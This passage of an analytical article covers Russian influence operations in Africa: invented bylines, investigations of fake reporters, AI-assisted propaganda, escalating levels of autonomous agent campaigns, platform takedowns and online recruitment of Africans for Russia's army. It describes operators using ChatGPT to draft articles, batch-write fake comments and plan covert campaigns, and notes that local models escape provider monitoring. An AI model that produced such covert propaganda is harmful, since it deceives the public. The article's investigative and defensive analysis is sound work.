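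That wording is reasonable for amplification, but the republication doesn't show who wrote the article. Even if a real South African academic had written it sincerely, Strategic Culture would have had good reason to copy it, because an attack on a Western NGO is more useful to Moscow when it comes from a South African newspaper. Republication is about as likely in that case as with a Russian-controlled author, so it does little to distinguish between them. The exact match doesn't help either, since anyone can copy a public webpage. An earlier version on a Russian site would be much better evidence, as would a copy containing passages that IOL's editors had cut.

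None of these clues identifies the firm or agency that employed the manager.

### Ghost reporters before Godsin

Al Jazeera's investigative unit had exposed a larger group of invented writers a year earlier, and it had evidence about money. Ritzen (2025), in *The ‘ghost reporters’ writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa*, reported that more than 15 writers who apparently did not exist had been credited with at least 200 articles since early 2021. One, Grégoire Cyrille Dongobada, was supposedly a Paris-based military analyst from the Central African Republic. He had at least 75 articles to his name, nearly all hostile to France's role in Africa and favourable to Russia's.

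Dongobada's profile picture was a mirrored photograph of Jean Claude Sendeoli, a teacher and football referee in Bangui. Sendeoli's funeral was in September 2020, five months before Dongobada's first article appeared.

The unit obtained WhatsApp messages in which Aubin Koutele, who runs a Togolese news site, offered an article to a Burkinabe newspaper. When the editor pointed out that it was unsigned, Koutele supplied Dongobada's name. He later paid about $80. In another message he mentioned a "client", and he had forwarded some of the messages from someone else. Koutele told Al Jazeera that he had been helping colleagues get published and denied acting as an intermediary in any influence campaign.

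The Word files contained Cyrillic metadata, which is odd for articles by French-speaking African journalists. One file also had a Russian phone number in the field for the last person to save it. A phone-lookup app connected the number to a Ghanaian-born Russian citizen whom CNN had linked in 2020 to the Internet Research Agency, Prigozhin's troll farm. He denied working for the agency at the time and didn't answer Al Jazeera's questions. Ritzen acknowledges that the number does not directly prove the man was involved.

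People usually forget that files carry metadata, so the metadata is harder to dismiss as planted to mislead. The payment also shows how a nonexistent analyst could be published in a real newspaper. The Company's files, which Forbidden Stories published in 2026, showed Russians buying articles in the region in much the same way.

### What the Graphika and CfA study counted

In August 2026 Graphika and CfA published a joint study that identified 44 invented people active between 2021 and 2026. They classed 35 as ghost reporters, invented bylines used to plant mainly pro-Russian articles in authentic African outlets. The other nine were fake experts who were quoted in articles, some written by real journalists. Whole articles appeared under Godsin's name, so he fits the definition of a ghost reporter despite his claim to expertise.

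The analysts started with websites that Al Jazeera, France 24 and CfA had already linked to ghost reporters. They used open sources to find more sites and text-based detection to find more names. Text-based detection generally means searching for wording that recurs where it shouldn't. If the same unusual paragraph appears under one name in Mali and another in Senegal, the second name is worth checking. A match is only a lead, because small news sites often copy each other and may change the byline.

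The analysts found 658 web addresses that carried a ghost reporter's byline or quoted a fake expert, an average of about 15 per persona. These included social media posts as well as articles. The material appeared on 138 websites and 113 Facebook accounts and pages. Some of the Facebook accounts belonged to real users or official Russian bodies.

A network graph of these links had clusters around 15 of the ghost reporters and 24 of the websites. The graph helps in deciding which editors to question first, but it doesn't show which of them took money.

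The analysts had high confidence that 38 of the 44 personas were fabricated and medium confidence that the other six were. Those six share names with real experts, but the experts hadn't promoted the articles, as authors usually do, and the analysts found nothing else connecting them to the articles. The ratings don't cover who controlled the personas.

The study also can't show how common fake bylines are in African media, or what share of them is Russian, because it counted only those that promoted mainly Russian interests. It covered only English- and French-language outlets. The total includes some fake African and West Asian journalists from Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned operation that planted stories about Ukrainian and Western corruption. Those stories did not target Africa.

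### What did AI change?

The first article by Dongobada, one of Russia's invented reporters, appeared 21 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and more articles appeared under his name than under Godsin's. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher, told Al Jazeera she was surprised that Dongobada's creators had used a dead man's photograph when they could have used AI.

Fake bylines can also be used without a foreign state's involvement. In September 2022, CfA reported that Independent Media's titles had published "Jamie Roz", an invented journalist, 75 times, including 69 times on IOL. CfA concluded that the articles were part of an effort to distract readers from the banking troubles of Independent Media's parent company, Sekunjalo, and from investigations into Chinese influence in South Africa. Three years later, Independent Media accounted for more than half of Godsin's publications.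 CfA left open whether outlets like these were willing participants or victims, but newsrooms that don't verify bylines are easy targets for invented authors either way.

ChatGPT probably helped mainly by saving labour. A team with a Russian-speaking manager could get fluent English articles without hiring an English-speaking writer, and could revise them very quickly. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

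Producing more text did not win No Bell a large following on Facebook, where one of its pages had about 3,000 followers and three newer ones had almost none. But because news websites published its articles, OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of category 4 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and rates how far an operation spreads.

Another Russian operation used AI more elaborately than No Bell but did worse. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes operators turning Russian texts into French video scripts and writing prompts for other companies' video generators. Some of the videos had an AI-generated newsreader. One video reached 63,300 views, but the operation's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and OpenAI rated the operation category 2. This rough comparison suggests that editors contributed more to No Bell's reach than ChatGPT did.

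AI can also make a persona harder to expose. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the people behind it mainly targeted France and gave their personas AI-generated photographs, videos and biographies. If Godsin's creators had used a newly generated face, a reverse-image search would not have found an original owner, but the email to Oslo would still have worked.

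Using ChatGPT also had a drawback for the operators, because OpenAI could read their manager's instructions. They could avoid this by running a model on their own computers. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware produced short political messages in the voice of a chosen persona.

### Drafting, automation and autonomous agents

In No Bell, people used AI for drafting, requesting each text and deciding where to send it. In automated posting, software generates and publishes material without a person approving every item. Meta found an example in an Israeli influence-for-hire operation whose targets included Togo, Gabon and Angola. The operators connected an AI company's model to clusters of fake accounts, which posted relevant comments under the operation's own posts to make them look popular.

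An autonomous agent would do more of the planning itself. Given a goal, it might choose an audience, see which messages worked and change its approach. Schroeder and colleagues describe a ladder with four levels:

1. People use AI to write or translate content.
2. People direct a set of synthetic personas.
3. Multiple agents adjust their messages and targets in response to the audience, with less supervision.
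4. The agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

Godsin's articles belong on the first level. The Israeli comment network is closer to the second, because writing a relevant comment is much simpler than adapting a campaign.

Some operators already ask AI for help with strategy. The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa* describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-war Russian military blog, who asked ChatGPT to help draft plans for covert campaigns. The plans included paid articles in French-language media, and one project had a proposed budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no evidence of matching activity on the ground in Africa. A person still chose the goals and would have had to carry out the plan.

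In their October 2026 review, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous "swarms" of agents were running influence operations at scale, although the components already exist. Meta found generative AI in every influence network in its August report, but it had not seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale either. Meta's finding carries some weight because it detects networks through their behaviour and technical traces, which fluent writing doesn't hide. Meta sees only its own platforms, though, and a swarm that convincingly imitated unrelated people would be the easiest kind to miss.

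Language will affect where such systems appear first. AI models perform less well in many African languages than in English, which makes a fully automated campaign harder to run in those languages but also weakens the automated moderation that might catch one. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with AI providing volume and translation while people provide local knowledge and credibility. Koutele's exchange with the Burkinabe newspaper took a few messages and about $80, and an AI agent could plausibly handle both the messages and the payment. But the editor was dealing with a fellow journalist with his own news site, and an agent would have to fake those credentials convincingly or recruit someone who had them.

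## What was taken down, and did it stay down?

CfA's Godsin investigation appeared in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard on 18 March 2026. By then several companies had already acted against the operation, and others acted because of CfA. Vanguard reports these removals, including its own:

| Who acted | What they removed | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Sunday Independent* | The Orania article | October 2025, over five months before CfA's report |
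| Meta | 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages | Before CfA's report |
| OpenAI | The ChatGPT account | Before CfA's report |
| Vanguard | Its Godsin articles and one by João Fabunmi | After CfA contacted the newspaper |
| The South African | Its Godsin article | After CfA's report |
| MSN | Two of at least nine Godsin articles | By March 2026, exact date not given |

Meta's integrity report for the first half of 2026 describes the network, but the counts of accounts and pages given here come from Vanguard. CfA can take credit for the removals at Vanguard and The South African. The two removals at MSN are harder to attribute, because MSN could have been responding to CfA, to OpenAI or to Independent Media's earlier retraction.

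Vanguard reports no removals for most copies of Godsin's articles. Independent Media's sites carried the largest share, and Vanguard describes the group removing only the Orania story. The *Sunday Independent* had not answered CfA's request for comment when the investigation came out. CfA classed nine of the 27 websites that ran the articles as actively pro-Russian, and their editors have little reason to delete articles they agree with.

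A press regulator can sometimes force a publisher to remove an article. South Africa's Press Council ordered Independent Media to apologise for and remove a column that compared a News24 journalist to the Nazi propagandist Leni Riefenstahl. The column's supposed author, Edmund Phiri, was probably another invented persona, according to News24 and the Digital Forensic Research Lab. But complaining about one article at a time is slow when an author has dozens.

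OpenAI's ban may not have hindered the operators much either. Vanguard notes that the user had been experimenting with several language models, so switching to another was probably easy. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes an unrelated campaign for the ruling party's candidate in Ghana's December 2024 presidential election. OpenAI linked the campaign to a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts before the vote, but the campaign's website and social media accounts kept publishing until the day after the election.

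The August 2026 study of 44 invented reporters and experts has led to no documented takedowns. Graphika's public summary lists none, though Graphika advertises a takedown timeline in the full report. Meta would find it hard to remove many of the copies on Facebook anyway, because a real person who shares a planted article isn't breaking a rule against fake accounts.

### Job adverts for a war

In December 2025 a South African man flew to Moscow, expecting to collect a lorry and drive on to a job in Poland. He ended up in the Russian army, according to Disinfo Digest's *Szczyt obietnic, sieci oszustów. Jak Rosja pozyskuje Afrykanów do wojny przeciwko Ukrainie* (2026). In 2026 iLAB investigated the websites and profiles that lure people in this way. Their purpose is to get recruits to sign up, whereas the Godsin articles tried to influence readers' opinion of France. But the two use some of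 the same methods and can be investigated in some of the same ways.

Nobody knows how many Africans have been recruited. According to The Insider, the investigative group INPACT obtained a list of 1,417 recruits from 35 African countries, and journalists who checked it against the men's digital footprints judged it authentic despite some errors. CfA applied a stricter test by trying to verify individual cases. It confirmed 60 cases in 16 countries, including 25 deaths, according to MyJoyOnline. The 42% death rate among these cases can't be applied to recruits in general, because a man who dies or is captured is much more likely to leave a public record than one who is still serving.

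iLAB and its partners mapped 289 digital assets, meaning websites, fake domains and social media profiles. allAfrica carries the fullest account, an analysis by Karen Allen of the Institute for Security Studies. The assets originated in Russia and Belarus but sat on Western servers. They advertised construction work, visa assistance and even film roles, some of them under the forged mastheads of Western news organisations. Investigators sorted them into as many as 33 recruitment operations and four main brands.

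Kenya's government puts the number of its citizens recruited at 289, of whom 64 have come home, according to *Report Maps 289 Online Channels Luring Kenyans to Fight for Russia* (Diarra, 2026). The 289 in the title is a separate count of online channels. Kenya's intelligence service has put the number of recruits at over 1,000.

The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, ran its own investigation and described it through EUvsDisinfo, its project on Russian disinformation. The EEAS found at least 35 websites in up to 40 languages and named four brands: Military Staff Agency, Work in Russia, IRC Russian Bear and Work Crew Agency. It is unclear whether these are the same as iLAB's four brands. Paid Facebook adverts aimed at Africans appeared in June 2026, and by the end of July the campaign had moved on to Latin America and Southeast Asia.

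### Linking the sites

iLAB treated shared IP addresses as a sign of common control. An IP address is the number that directs traffic to a server. Anyone can look up the address behind a domain name, and databases list the other domains that have used it. If a site offering building work and a site offering film roles share an address, one operator may run both.

But shared hosting weakens this clue, as in the earlier example of the three Facebook pages, and some security services give many websites the same public address while hiding where each one is hosted. The number of sites under study matters too. Suppose 200 unconnected recruiters each put one website on one of 1,000 servers, chosen at random. There are 19,900 possible pairs of sites (200 × 199 ÷ 2), and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a server, so about 20 pairs would share one by chance. Ten recruitment sites on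 a single server would be much stronger evidence, because that would almost never happen by chance.

The EEAS had a better clue, because three of the four brands it examined used the same WhatsApp contact details, which led to a Russian-registered organisation called Central Headquarters. A recruiter can share a server with strangers without knowing it, but has to choose which phone number to give applicants. The shared contact details still don't prove common ownership, because several independent marketers could be passing applicants to one agency for a fee.

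### Burn and replace

Many of the recruitment websites are disposable. When a platform or hosting company removes one, the recruiters abandon it and put up another, a strategy iLAB's investigators call "burn and replace". The parts that are hard to rebuild, such as the contacts, the payment arrangements and the people who answer messages, survive the removal.

If a platform takes five days to find and remove a site, and the recruiters take one day to replace it, they are online for five days in every six, or 83% of the time. This is true however many sites the platform removes. Finding and removing each site in one day would lower the figure to 50%, but recruiters who keep a spare site ready would lose no time.

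The EEAS found a variant in which the advert links to a newly registered domain that only forwards visitors to the real recruitment site. Removing the forwarding domain breaks that advert but does not affect the recruitment site.

allAfrica reports that content Meta has removed often resurfaces quickly, so for at least some of these campaigns it did not stay down. Removals still do some good, because links already shared stop working and a new Facebook page starts without the old one's followers.

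iLAB's investigators also say that the recruiters use AI to "spin up a new site" and hide behind synthetic personae on Facebook. This is plausible, but allAfrica's account gives no example and doesn't explain how the investigators recognised AI. EUvsDisinfo likewise calls some recruitment posters AI-generated without describing a test. Copying a template is also a quick way to make a website, and the EEAS found recruiters using an ordinary app-building service for pages that collected applicants' contact details. AI would probably help more with languages, since a small team could hardly write advertisements in 40 of them unaided.

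### Is this a state operation?

The recruits are certainly for the Russian state, since they sign Ministry of Defence contracts, according to ADF's *Russian Recruiters Target Africans as Fodder for War* (2026). *Russia's exploitation of foreign fighters in its war against Ukraine*, a report by the international human rights federation FIDH, argues that Russia's leadership opted for an "institutionalised recruitment system" that preys on poor foreigners. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, denies that anyone is being recruited, and DW quotes him as saying that volunteers arrive in full compliance with Russian law. But the man who expected to drive a lorry in Poland does not appear to have volunteered to fight.

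It's much less clear that the state runs the websites. iLAB describes a decentralised mix of Russian companies and freelancers from elsewhere. Some of the brands claimed to represent the Russian state but did not substantiate this. A private recruiter has a motive to make that claim, because a government job sounds safer than one from a stranger.

Payments could sustain such a system without central direction. Russia pays people who bring in recruits, and a private market has grown up around the payments. A reporter from the Russian investigative outlet iStories took a job at one of the larger firms, Voevoda, and found that it worked like multi-level marketing. According to Meduza's *iStories investigation shows how Russia recruits soldiers for its war against Ukraine* (2026), a good recruiter there can earn millions of roubles, and phone numbers of potential recruits cost as little as 12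 cents each. The investigation covers the wider recruitment market and doesn't show who paid for the African adverts, but it does show that a state can create such a system by offering a bounty, without planning each campaign.

Individuals can work in the same way. ADF describes a woman whose Telegram channel, "Friend of Russia", grew from about 1,100 subscribers in September 2024 to about 21,000 in early 2026. The BBC identified more than 490 invitations she posted in 2025 for men from countries including Nigeria, Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire. One recruit said she asked for $3,000 of his $5,000 signing bonus to keep him out of combat. The army sent him to the front after ten days' training. Someone under orders to fill the ranks would not need to sell exemptions, so she seems to have been working at least partly for herself.

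The best evidence of a closer state connection comes from the EEAS. Central Headquarters shares its location with a training centre for a volunteer battalion in Russia's Bashkortostan region. Investigators also linked one Work Crew Agency domain to Roman Saponkov, a military blogger with past ties to Wagner. But EUvsDisinfo describes full attribution to Russia as "still pending".

In February 2026 the Kremlin banned recruitment from 43 "friendly" countries, including Brazil, so it evidently believes it can control who enters the army. But the EEAS found a recruitment domain dedicated to Brazil. The domain may predate the ban, or the recruiters may have ignored the ban. On present evidence, the Russian state created the demand and pays for the recruits, while mostly private sellers compete to supply them.

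### What should the platforms do?

iLAB wants Meta, TikTok and Google to stop treating each advert as a separate problem and to investigate the billing records and account details behind it. A recruiter can replace a website in a day, but if one bank card has paid for adverts from 20 supposedly unrelated staffing agencies, the platform can close all 20 accounts and refuse the card in future. This attacks the part of the operation that "burn and replace" protects.

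It wouldn't stop everyone. Recruiters can use prepaid cards, rent someone else's advertising account, or recruit through a Telegram channel without buying adverts. But it would make replacement slower and more expensive, with little burden on honest advertisers.

The platforms have responded mainly by removing content. The EEAS flagged 85 paid adverts to Meta, and 78 of them later became inaccessible. Meta probably removed many of these, though some may have ended on their own. allAfrica includes no reply from Meta, TikTok or Google to the proposal about billing records. Allen writes that technology companies have resisted tighter rules for fear of being accused of censorship. That worry is reasonable for political commentary, where a moderator may have to judge an opinion, but much less reasonable for a paid advert offering a construction job that doesn't exist, which already breaks the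 platforms' rules.

Justin Arenstein, CfA's head, hopes that exposure will push regulators to act too. He points out that every country has laws against fraud, human trafficking and organised crime, so African governments don't need to write new ones. Kenyan prosecutors have used such laws to charge the head of a recruitment firm over 22 Kenyans whom the authorities found in a building near Nairobi before they could travel.

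A case against a platform is harder. Tina Power, a South African lawyer who runs the consultancy Power Law Africa, agrees with Arenstein about enforcement but warns that "procedural questions of jurisdiction and enforcement" complicate it. A Kenyan judge has to decide whether a Kenyan court can hear a claim against an American company before deciding whether the company should have stopped an advert. If the claimant wins, the ruling still has to be enforced against a company with few local assets. The billing records may be in a third country, which has its own rules on handing them over.

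Power thinks these obstacles are "not insurmountable", and notes that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is developing guidelines on platform accountability. A more practical step is the network proposed in EUISS's *Countering Russian recruitment in Africa and beyond*, through which African countries, Ukraine and the EU would share intelligence and cooperate on policing and victim support. This would help when evidence is scattered across several countries, but it wouldn't give a court power over a platform.

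### How to tell whether a takedown worked

Meta removed 37 accounts and 29 pages, but those counts are a poor measure of how much influence the operation lost, because one page may have a large audience and another almost none. No Bell's pages had small followings, and most of its reach came from news sites outside Meta's control.

Follower counts can make a takedown look more successful than it is. The Ghanaian campaign's Instagram account had about 900,000 followers, but OpenAI found that 54% of them also followed one account about Australian legislation, which suggests that someone had bought them. Many posts had 30 to 32 comments, and the operators had regularly used ChatGPT to write comments in batches of 30. OpenAI estimated that most posts had attracted between zero and two real comments.

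Better measures would follow the operation after the removal:

- **Time to return:** how long the operators take to get a working replacement online.
- **Audience regained:** how many real people the replacement reaches, compared with the original, after a week or a month.
- **Advertising cost:** how much the operators spend for each person who contacts them.

Total advertising spending would be misleading without the number of contacts. If spending doubles and contacts stay the same, the takedowns have made recruitment twice as expensive. If both double, the operation is growing.

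Suppose one platform removes 100 recruitment pages, and replacements reach 90% of the old audience within two days. Another platform closes a single payment account, and after a month the recruiters have regained only 20% of their audience. The second platform has done far more to protect people, even though the first can list more removals in its transparency report.

Outside researchers could use a search engine to count how many copies of planted articles are still online after three months, but only the publishers know how many people read them. Outsiders can also count newly registered recruitment domains, as the EEAS does each month. A rise might mean either that the campaign is expanding or that removals are forcing the recruiters to replace more sites, and the platforms hold the data that would show which.

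Even a lasting fall in recruitment might not be due to takedowns. EUvsDisinfo reports that Russia's recruitment is already declining as casualties rise and bonuses shrink. A platform that claims credit for a fall should compare recruitment in the countries where it acted with that in similar countries where it didn't.
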